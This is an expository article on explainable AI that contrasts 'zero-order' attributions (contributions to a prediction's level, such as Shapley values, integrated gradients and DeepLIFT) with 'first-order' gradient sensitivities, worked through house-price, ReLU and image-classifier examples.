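# Zero-order and first-order explanations: what a prediction rests on and what it is sensitive to

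## Two questions about one prediction

A zero-order explanation of a model's prediction describes which input features make up the predicted value. A first-order explanation describes which features would change the prediction if they changed very slightly. The difference is between level and slope, and the two explanations can include different features for the same prediction.

Zero-order and first-order explanations both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to explain the outputs of models too complicated to understand by inspection. Its most common tool is feature attribution. An attribution method gives every input feature a number for a single prediction, such as a diagnosis or a credit score, and users read the features with the largest numbers as the reasons for that prediction. Different methods often rank the features differently. Sarpong and Commey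 (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that such conflicts come more from differences in what the methods measure than from differences in quality. Methods can measure level or slope, among other things, and a model with two features is enough to show the difference between them.

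### A house price

A model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x). Suppose that a model predicts the price of a house, in thousands of euros, as

f = 50 + 3 × floor area in square metres + 20 × number of bathrooms.

For a house with 100 square metres and 2 bathrooms the prediction is 50 + 300 + 40 = 390.

The gradient lists the partial derivatives of f at a given input, one for each feature. Each partial derivative, or slope, is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. For this house the gradient is (3, 20), so one more square metre adds 3,000 euros to the prediction and one more bathroom adds 20,000.

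Explaining the level of a prediction requires a reference input to compare the house with, called the baseline. Here the baseline is a typical house of 70 square metres with 1 bathroom, for which the model predicts 280. The model predicts 110 more for the house under study, and a feature's contribution is the part of this difference attributed to it. The extra 30 square metres contribute 3 × 30 = 90 and the extra bathroom contributes 20. These contributions add up to exactly 110, the full difference. This property is called completeness (also "summation to delta", "local accuracy" or "efficiency").

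Floor area therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the difference in predicted price between this house and a typical one, while the slope for bathrooms is almost seven times as steep. Floor area is the answer for a buyer who wants to know why the house costs more than most, and bathrooms are the answer for an owner who wants to know which feature would add the most per extra unit. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its slope multiplied by its distance from the baseline. Floor area contributes more despite its shallower slope because it is thirty units from the baseline, while the bathroom count is only one unit away.

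In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point with an investment example. Their model predicts capital after ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An investor with more money to invest should put it into the second, regardless of how much is already in each. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first.

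A slope is also most informative when the model is linear because, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out, a linear function's value and gradient at one point determine the whole function. Anyone who knows the prediction of 390, the slopes of 3 and 20, and that the model is linear can work out the constant of 50 and price every other house. If the function wiggles rapidly, the gradient at a point reflects the local wiggle and doesn't show how the function behaves farther away.

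### Terminology

The names come from calculus, where the value of a function counts as its derivative of order zero and the gradient collects its derivatives of order one. Both appear in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point x:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + (∂f/∂x₁)h₁ + … + (∂f/∂x_d)h_d.

The term f(x) is of order zero, the terms with first partial derivatives are of order one, and further terms with higher derivatives would refine the approximation. The same names are standard in optimisation. A zero-order algorithm looks for the minimum of a function using only the function's values, and a first-order algorithm also uses gradients. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that, for one well-behaved class of functions, the best first-order algorithm is better than the best zero-order one by a factor of roughly the number of parameters.

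The terms "zero-order explanation" and "first-order explanation" do not appear to be standard in research on explanation. Ancona and colleagues use "global" and "local" attribution. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, use the more common terms, "attribution" for level and "sensitivity" for slope. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) comes closest, expanding a model around a chosen point and treating the "zero-order term" and the "first-order term" separately. But its zero-order term is a constant, the model's value at the chosen point, and is not attributed to any feature, just as the typical house's 280 is not attributed to area or bathrooms.

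"First-order" can also refer to how many features are scored together. In *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024), a first-order explanation scores features one at a time, and a second-order explanation scores them in pairs. The paper's example is "That was not bad", which a model classifies as positive. A first-order method gives high scores to "not" and "bad" but doesn't show that each word matters little without the other. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) scores pairs by applying an attribution method twice, much as differentiating twice gives a second derivative. In this sense, the contributions of 90 and 20 are first-order, although they describe the prediction's level.

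Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the label in another way, for techniques that compute first derivatives. They include both the plain gradient, which is a slope, and the gradient multiplied by the input, which is a contribution measured from zero. "Sensitivity" is also ambiguous. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, apply "sensitivity analysis" to every method that alters inputs and records the change in output, including SHAP, a widely used method whose scores are contributions. Readers of an attribution study have to check which quantity was computed, because these terms do not identify it.

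### Units and baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues point out that slopes and contributions have different units. A slope has units of output per unit of input, so the house has one slope in thousands of euros per square metre and another in thousands of euros per bathroom. The sum of the slopes, 23, is meaningless because their units differ. Contributions can be added because they all have the units of the output, in this case thousands of euros.

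A ranking of slopes therefore depends on the choice of units. If the model takes floor area in tens of square metres, the coefficient becomes 30 instead of 3, and area now has a steeper slope than bathrooms. The predictions stay the same, and so does the contribution of area, because the house is 3 of the new units above the baseline and 3 × 30 is still 90.

The contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a house with 100 square metres and 1 bathroom, the difference to explain shrinks to 20, all of which is attributed to the second bathroom. Floor area contributes nothing because the two houses have the same area, even though its slope is still 3.

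| Description of the same prediction | Slope, area | Slope, bathrooms | Contribution, area | Contribution, bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 70 m², 1 bathroom | 3 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Same baseline, area in tens of m² | 30 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Baseline of 100 m², 1 bathroom | 3 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Baseline of 0 m², 0 bathrooms | 3 | 20 | 300 | 40 |

Analysts often reduce the dependence on units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the data before they compare slopes. This makes the comparison fairer but ties the ranking to a particular data set. The problem mostly disappears for images, since every pixel has the same scale.

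No baseline is neutral. Sarpong and Commey list the usual candidates: a vector of zeros, the population mean, or a sample from the training data. Zeros are a frequent default for neural networks, and the last row of the table uses them for the house. The contributions now add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this house and its prediction for a house with no floor area and no bathrooms, which is still 50. A baseline of zero also makes the contributions depend on where a scale begins. If the data recorded floor area as square metres above 70, zero would mean an ordinary house size, and the contribution of area would drop from 300 to 90. Mamalakis and colleagues mention the change from Kelvin to Celsius as a practical case. Such a shift doesn't change the gradients, provided that the model is adjusted to make the same predictions as before.

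Koenen and Wright show both effects in a simulation. They generated data from the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus random noise, trained a neural network on 2,000 cases, and compared attribution methods on 1,000 others. The plain gradient was close to 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄, whatever values these features had. X₄ is either 0 or 1, and its gradient was about 1 even when X₄ was 0 and added nothing to the outcome. Contributions varied from case to case, but their size depended on the baseline. X₂ has a mean of 2, so its average contribution should be 2 with a baseline of zero and zero with the mean as baseline. Koenen and Wright conclude that a feature with a large score can become irrelevant under another baseline.

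Mamalakis and colleagues consider the curved function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0), where its value is 1. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so they conclude that the function is more sensitive to x₁. They attribute the value to x₂, because sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1. This attribution counts the whole of each feature's term. A contribution in the stricter sense is measured from a baseline input, so it again depends on which baseline is chosen. Against (0, 0) itself, both contributions are zero. Against (0, π/2), where the function is zero, x₂ contributes 1 and x₁ contributes nothing. For curved functions, multiplying the slope at the input by the distance from the baseline is no longer enough to calculate a contribution. One response is integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along the straight path from the baseline to the input. It was designed partly for saturation, where a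 feature has already moved the output as far as it can.

### Credit when features interact

In the house model each feature has its own term, so it is clear how much of the 110 belongs to each. Suppose instead that every bathroom also raises the value of every square metre, which adds a term of 0.5 × area × bathrooms to the formula. The prediction becomes 490 for the house and 315 for the typical house, a difference of 175. If we start from the typical house and enlarge it before adding the bathroom, the enlargement adds 105 and the bathroom adds 70. If we add the bathroom first, it adds 55 and the enlargement adds 120. Both orders account for all 175, and nothing in the model favours either one.

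The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, averages over every order. Let d be the number of features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". The contribution of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

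We can check this on the original house. Let "absent" mean that a feature has its baseline value. Then v is 280 with neither feature present, 370 with area alone, 300 with bathrooms alone and 390 with both. With two features, both weights are 1/2, so area receives ½(370 − 280) + ½(390 − 300) = 90 and bathrooms receive ½(300 − 280) + ½(390 − 370) = 20, as before. In the version with the extra term, area receives 112.5 and bathrooms 62.5, which add up to 175. Completeness always holds because, in every order, the steps lead from the baseline prediction to the actual one.

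The number of values of v required doubles with each added feature. Two features require four values and twenty require more than a million, so practical methods estimate the average from a sample. Rawal and colleagues report that SHAP, by default, runs the model 500 additional times for each prediction it explains.

It is harder to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey regard this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. An analyst can fill in the missing features from a baseline, as in the check above, or average the predictions over cases that share the present features. The two methods agree in general only when the features are independent of one another. Suppose that houses with two bathrooms average 90 square metres. Under the averaging rule, v for bathrooms alone is 50 + 270 + 40 = 360, whereas the baseline rule gave 300.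 The bathroom count is then credited for floor area, because houses with two bathrooms tend to be large.

### Causal relevance

Saying that a prediction "rests on" a feature is easily read as a causal claim, which could mean two things. A feature is causally relevant in the model if some intervention on it (setting its value by hand), with other values suitably held fixed, changes the model's output. The definition also applies to values inside a network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes an internal state as playing no causal role if interventions on it never affect the model's input–output behaviour. A feature is causally relevant in the world if changing the real quantity it records would change the real outcome. For the house, the number of bathrooms is causally relevant in the model if changing the number in the bathroom field changes the prediction,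 and in the world if installing a bathroom changes the sale price.

Slopes and contributions are both evidence about the model, but they vary in strength. If the exact slope for a feature is not zero, some small change in that feature alone would change the output, provided the feature can take the values in between. The number of bathrooms cannot, since no house has 2.01 of them. A nonzero slope also does not show what a change of realistic size would do. A slope of zero is weaker evidence still, since the function may be flat at this input and steep a little further on. A contribution of zero may mean only that the feature has its baseline value. Floor area contributed zero in the comparison with another house of 100 square metres, although ten more square metres would have raised the prediction by 30.

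A contribution can also be positive for a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the data include the number of parking spaces, which the formula does not use, and larger houses have more of them. Under the averaging rule for absent features, parking gets some of the credit because it carries information about floor area. Yet changing the number of parking spaces would not change any prediction.

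It is harder to draw conclusions about the world than about the model. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with causal effect among the major sources of misinterpretation. They note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions. If houses with a second bathroom also tend to be newer, a model without access to age may use the bathroom count as a proxy for it. An owner who adds a bathroom would then raise the prediction by 20,000 euros but the sale price by less, even though the slope of 20 and the contribution of 20 would both describe the model correctly.

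This gap matters particularly to scientists. Rawal and colleagues describe an emerging practice in which researchers train a model on data about a phenomenon, explain the model's predictions, and treat the explanations as hypotheses about the phenomenon. They warn that explanations based on altered inputs sometimes suggest incorrect hypotheses. An analyst can often settle how a change affects the model's prediction by changing the input and running the model again. Finding out how an added bathroom affects a real house's price would require installing bathrooms in a randomly chosen half of a group of houses and comparing the sale prices of the two halves.

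## A flat stretch in the function: zero slope, full contribution

In the house model, the slope for floor area is 3 at every input, so floor area contributes 3 times its distance from the baseline. Neural networks compute curved or bent functions, and where the function levels off, a feature can have zero slope and still account for the whole output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network computes

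f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Below x = 1, f(x) = x and the slope is 1. Above x = 1, the ReLU returns 0, so f(x) = 1 and the slope is 0. The output is 1 at the input x = 2 and 0 at the baseline x = 0. Since x is the only feature, completeness gives it a contribution of 1, even though the slope at the input is 0.

This is an example of saturation. Both numbers describe the network correctly. The slope is 0 because a small change in x has no effect, and x could fall from 2 to 1 before the output changed. The contribution is 1 because setting x to 0 removes the whole output. That intervention also shows that x is causally relevant in the model, so the zero slope does not mean that the network ignores x.

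Saturation is common in classifiers because a probability cannot exceed 1. Many models compute a logit z and convert it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the same small change in z moves the probability about 250 times less at p = 0.999. Analysts can avoid this flat stretch by explaining the logit instead, but units inside the network and the attention weights of language models can also saturate.

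Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the gradient fails a basic requirement they call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature should receive a nonzero score. This requirement is reasonable for a score that explains the output's level, but 0 is the right answer for a user who wants to know whether a slightly different x would change the output.

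Probing a wider neighbourhood doesn't necessarily help. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs at inputs near the one under study. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that these inputs may all lie on the flat stretch, as every input within a distance of 1 does in their example.

### A peak instead of a plateau

A slope can also be zero at a single point. In the earlier example of sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), Mamalakis and colleagues assign the slope to x₁ and the value to x₂. The cosine is at its peak there, so its slope is zero at that point but not nearby. Changing x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output by about 0.005, and changing it by 1 lowers the output by 0.46.

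Crediting each feature with its whole term makes the answer depend on how the formula is written. The same function can be written as

(sin(x₁) + 1) + (cos(x₂) − 1),

and at (0, 0) the first term is now 1 and the second is 0. Nothing about the function has changed, yet the value now seems to belong to x₁. A baseline removes the ambiguity, because any constant moved from one term to the other cancels when we subtract the term's value at the baseline.

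Mamalakis and colleagues equate a feature's contribution with the value of its term "when considering a zero baseline". This works if every term is zero when its feature is zero, but cos(0) is 1. Their answer for the sine and cosine matches only the first of these baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Contribution, x₁ | Contribution, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, π/2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−π/2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
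| (π/2, π) | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is zero at the first three baselines, and in each case the contributions add up to 1. However, which feature gets the credit depends on the baseline.

### Adding up slopes along a path

The flat example seems to suggest that slopes contain no information about level. In fact they contain all of it, provided that we collect them on the way from the baseline to the input. For a single feature this is the fundamental theorem of calculus:

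f(x) − f(x′) = ∫ f′(t) dt, with t running from x′ to x.

In the flat example, the slope is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then 0 as it goes from 1 to 2, so the integral is 1 + 0 = 1, the full change in output.

For several features we need a path through the space of inputs. The simplest is the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, which passes through the points x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output F changes along this line at the rate

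Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ,

where each partial derivative takes its value at the current point of the line. Integrating both sides over α gives

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The i-th term of this sum is the integrated gradient of feature i, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose as that feature's contribution. The equation also proves completeness, the property that the terms add up to the difference in output.

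An integrated gradient is therefore the feature's distance from the baseline multiplied by the average slope along the line. In the flat example, the distance is 2 and the average slope is ½, so the contribution is 1. In the house model with the extra term of 0.5 × area × bathrooms, the slope for area rises from 3.5 to 4 between the typical house and the larger one. The average is 3.75, so area contributes 30 × 3.75 = 112.5. The slope for bathrooms rises from 55 to 70, with an average of 62.5, so the one extra bathroom contributes 62.5. Both contributions match the Shapley values, although the two methods do not agree in general.

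The proof requires the output to change continuously, as it does in ReLU networks despite their corners. A decision tree doesn't meet this condition because its output jumps from one constant to another. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so the integral is zero even when the tree gives different outputs at the two ends.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With 21 points, the calculation for the flat example gives 0.95 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. They advise users to compare the sum of the contributions with the difference in output and to add points if the two don't match.

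The derivation shows that the slopes along the whole path determine the change in level. The slope at the input alone does not, and neither do the slopes at both ends together. For example, f and g(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − x) both have value 0 and slope 1 at x = 0, and slope 0 at x = 2, but f rises by 1 between those points and g rises by 1.5.

A slope of zero everywhere is much stronger evidence that a function doesn't depend on its input than a slope of zero at one input. If a differentiable function has zero gradient throughout a connected domain, integrating the gradient along any path gives zero, so the function is constant. Likewise, a single feature has no effect over an unbroken range of its values if its slope is zero throughout that range, whatever fixed values the other features have. The range must be unbroken because a function defined only for inputs between 0 and 1 and between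 2 and 3 could equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. Its slope would be zero everywhere on its domain, but its value would still depend on its input.

### Gradient × input

Integrated gradients require many slope calculations. A cheaper method, gradient × input, takes the slope at the input and multiplies it by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

This amounts to assuming a baseline of zero and a constant slope from there to the input. The assumption holds for a linear function. In the original house model, the method gives the same contributions, 300 and 40, as the baseline of zero did earlier.

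It also holds for ReLU networks without bias terms. A bias is a constant that the network adds inside a unit, like the two 1s in the flat example. Without biases, multiplying all inputs by a positive number k multiplies every value inside the network by k, so f(kx) = k f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives Euler's theorem for such functions:

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

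The slopes of such a network are constant along the line from zero to the input, so gradient × input gives the same contributions as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

Biases break this agreement. In the flat example, gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0 instead of 1. It can also overstate a contribution. At x = 2, the function ReLU(x − 1) has value 1 and slope 1, so gradient × input gives 2 × 1 = 2, twice the actual output. The method treats the slope at the input as if it applied all the way from x = 0, although the function is flat until x reaches 1.

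A feature with the value zero always receives a score of zero, which Mamalakis and colleagues call being "ignorant to zero input". When every input to a sum of cosines is zero, each term adds 1 to the output, but every feature scores zero. Mamalakis and colleagues add that such scores are more informative when read as comparisons with a blank input. Read that way, the zeros are correct, because the input is identical to the blank one.

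*Feature Attribution from First Principles* gives a more general result about this method. Suppose an attribution method is complete, gives nothing to features the model never uses, and is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For a smooth model, its scores must then equal slope times distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also gives nearly equal scores to models with nearly equal outputs, the model's greatest curvature limits the size of the remainder. The paper takes this as evidence that the usual requirements are too restrictive, since they push different methods towards gradient × input.

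The flat example shows that this result may have little practical use. If we round off the corner to make the function smooth, the curvature there becomes very large, and so does the limit on the remainder. At x = 2, slope times distance is zero, so the remainder is the entire contribution. The result constrains attributions tightly only for models that are close to linear, where most methods agree anyway. Ancona and colleagues observed such agreement in a shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context.

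### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT is a faster alternative to integrated gradients. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, records the values inside the network, and then works backwards from the output. At each nonlinear unit it replaces the slope with a finite difference,

(output at input − output at baseline) / (value entering at input − value entering at baseline).

In the flat example, the value entering the ReLU is 1 − x, which is 1 at the baseline and −1 at the input. The ReLU returns 1 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so the finite difference is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1. The contribution is nonzero despite the zero slope at the input because the finite difference covers the whole step from the baseline.

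Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores usually correlate closely with integrated gradients. DeepLIFT no longer approximates integrated gradients well when a network multiplies two signals together, as some text networks do, and it then loses completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a different objection. The chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that also passes scores back through the layers, has the same weakness. Their example compares

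ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's finite differences give contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's discrepancy is a serious flaw if the scores should describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less serious if they should describe how a particular network arrives at its output.

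### Why one map cannot do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that a set of scores with only one number per input feature cannot, in general, capture both slope and level. Their result concerns piecewise-linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. Such a function divides the input space into regions, and within each region it equals w·x + b, with fixed slopes w and constant b.

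They set two requirements:

- **Weak dependence.** Within a region, the scores stay the same for every input and depend only on that region's w and b. The gradient satisfies this.
- **Completeness.** Someone who knows the scores and the input can work out the output. In a second version, someone who knows the scores at both the input and the baseline, together with those two points, can work out the difference in output.

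This notion of completeness is weaker than the usual one because it doesn't require the scores to add up to a particular value, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

The proof works by counting parameters. With D features, a linear function has D + 1 parameters, namely D slopes and one constant. There are only D scores, so two different functions must share the same scores. Their outputs differ somewhere in any region, so the scores can't determine the output throughout it. (This argument requires the scores to vary continuously with w and b. Otherwise one could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does this.) With a baseline, the missing information is the difference between the constants of the two regions. The functions f and g above show the problem for the gradient. Their slopes match at both 0 and 2, but one function rises by 1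 and the other by 1.5.

The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, if the whole model is linear, or if the input and baseline lie in the same region. The original house model is linear, so its slopes alone determine the price difference between any two houses.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. (It is 0 elsewhere, but the straight paths in the example never go there.) With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give these contributions:

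| Input | Slopes at input | Contribution, x₁ | Contribution, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10 | 6 |

Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two rows counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to x₁ at all three inputs. This is a problem only if contributions are supposed to rank features by their slope at the input. Two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies where x₂ has the steeper slope, so x₂ accounts for more of the increase.

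*Feature Attribution from First Principles* derives a similar contradiction from a step function, which is 0 for negative x₁ and 1 otherwise. If a feature must score zero wherever small changes to it have no effect, every feature scores zero far to the right of the step. But if the baseline is on the left, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

The remedy that Srinivas and Fleuret propose is to give scores to the biases as well. If we multiply the inputs and all the biases of a ReLU network by k, the output is also multiplied by k, so Euler's theorem applies again:

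f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ.

They call the input slopes and the bias terms together the full gradient, which satisfies both requirements. If we write the flat example as a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, then at x = 2 the input term is 0, the term for a is 1 and the term for b is 0. The full gradient accounts for the entire output and attributes all of it to the constant a.

This accurately describes the network's arithmetic at x = 2, where the output is just the constant, but it does little to help a user who wants to know what x had to do with the result. Even with the remedy, the explanation still depends on where a scale begins. For example, recording floor area as square metres above 70 would move 210 from the input term for area to the model's constant.

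The list of scores is also long, because a large network has many biases. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single map called FullGrad. They acknowledge that their impossibility result applies to this map too, because it has only one score per pixel.

### The choice of path and baseline

Integrated gradients require a choice of path and baseline, and critics can call both choices arbitrary. Completeness holds for any smooth path between the two points, so it gives no reason to prefer the straight line. For example, we can enlarge the house before adding the bathroom or do the reverse, and in the model with the extra term, these two paths split the 175 differently.

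Sundararajan and colleagues reply with a result that Eric Friedman proved for the economic problem of dividing a project's cost among its participants. It implies that only methods based on paths give scores that are complete and linear, are zero for unused features, and do not depend on how a network implements its function. They also require symmetry, meaning that two features should receive equal credit if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. On any other path, one feature moves ahead of another for part of the way, and one can construct a symmetric function that changes only on that part.

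The argument rules out other single paths, but not averages over several. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is also symmetric, and it averages over all the paths that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller number along the whole line, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

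Their practical arguments for the straight line are more persuasive. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them from baseline to input one at a time, in even a single order, requires 10,000 runs of the network. The Shapley value also depends on mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like the training data. But the straight line can have the same problem, since a half-darkened image or a point halfway between two words may also be unlike the training data.

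The same example shows that slopes and contributions can both miss a cause. At (1, 3), x₂ has a slope of 0 and an integrated gradient of 0, yet setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₂ is causally relevant in the model. Its Shapley value is ½, which doesn't match the effect of this intervention either. No pair of scores could match every intervention, because setting x₁, x₂ or both to 0 lowers the output by 1 in each case, whereas two scores of 1 add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

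The baseline is harder to defend than the path. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame by imagining the absence of a cause, and that a baseline represents this absence. They recommend one with an output near zero, but add that this is not enough, since a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". The baseline should therefore also contain no signal, like a black image. For text they use a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

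These recommendations work best where absence has a clear meaning. A house with no floor area is not a neutral baseline, and sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) is zero at many inputs, so zero output does not identify a single baseline. A better defence of using a baseline is that it is part of the question. "Why does this house cost more than a typical one?" and "Why does it cost more than the one next door?" need different answers. This defence requires the user to state the comparison, and a default baseline of zeros lets them skip that step.

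Some methods, such as expected gradients, average over several baselines. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show that gradient × input, integrated gradients and expected gradients can all be written as an average slope multiplied by the distance from a baseline. The methods differ in their choice of baseline and in where they average the slopes. Deng and colleagues consider it unresolved which attribution methods faithfully reflect a network's decisions.

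*Feature Attribution from First Principles* gives a short proof that completeness becomes contradictory without a baseline. If a model always returns 5, no feature has any effect, so every contribution should be zero. But without a baseline, completeness requires the contributions to add up to 5.

The paper proposes dropping completeness and keeping only linearity. It begins with simple models that return 1 inside a box-shaped region of the input space and 0 outside. Sums of many such models with small boxes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a curve. Once someone decides how to score the features of a box, linearity and a continuity condition determine the scores for every model that can be approximated this way. Each score is a weighted sum, or integral, of the model's outputs over the input space.

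The analyst now has to choose the weights. One choice scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary, so the score describes the output's level. For linear models without a constant, another choice gives the coefficients, which are slopes. The first choice can also credit features that the model ignores. If the model returns x₂, and both features range from 0 to 1, x₁ receives a score of ½.

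The continuity condition offers some protection that integrated gradients lack, because it requires models with nearly equal outputs to receive nearly equal scores. Suppose we add a small ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)), to a model. No output changes by more than 0.01. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the ripple adds 10 to the slope for x₁ and subtracts 10 from the slope for x₂. The integrated gradients change by the same amounts, but they still add up to the correct total because the two errors cancel.

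## Image classifiers: what makes this a car, and what would make it more of a car

Neural network researchers first argued about level and slope when studying image classifiers. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one logit, or score, for each class. Researchers usually display each pixel's attribution score in a heatmap that highlights the highest-scoring pixels.

### Gradient heatmaps

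Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a single classification by the gradient of the class probability in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). They kept the signs of the slopes, which show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the probability.

In one example, Baehrens and colleagues explain a classifier that uses flower measurements to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The explanations show that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones, which a single ranking of features for the whole data set would hide. They also applied the method to drug discovery, where chemists modify a promising compound to improve its properties. The gradient suits this use because a chemist who wants to know which modification would make a compound less toxic is asking about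 slope. They note that their explanation becomes zero where the probability is flat, which is the saturation problem again.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended gradient explanations to deep image classifiers. They start from a linear model, where the score for a class is w·x + b, and take the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network isn't linear, so they approximate it near the image with a first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the partial derivatives of the class score. The heatmap shows each pixel's largest absolute derivative across its three colour channels. Computing the derivatives takes a single backward pass.

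Simonyan and colleagues interpret the brightest pixels as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which follows from the definition of a gradient. They also expected these pixels to show where the object is, though the definition doesn't guarantee this. To test it, they used the heatmaps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and reached an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. But Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, still treat it as an untested assumption that large gradients pick out the features relevant to the task.

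Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that a gradient heatmap for a linear model uses each pixel's weight and ignores its value. A black pixel with the value 0 and a large weight therefore looks important although it adds nothing to the score.

### The objection to gradients

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) argues that partial derivatives show what change would make an image more or less like a car, but do not explain "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image". *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) adds that the squared partial derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient. A gradient heatmap therefore divides up a measure of how steep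 the function is at this image, rather than the score itself.

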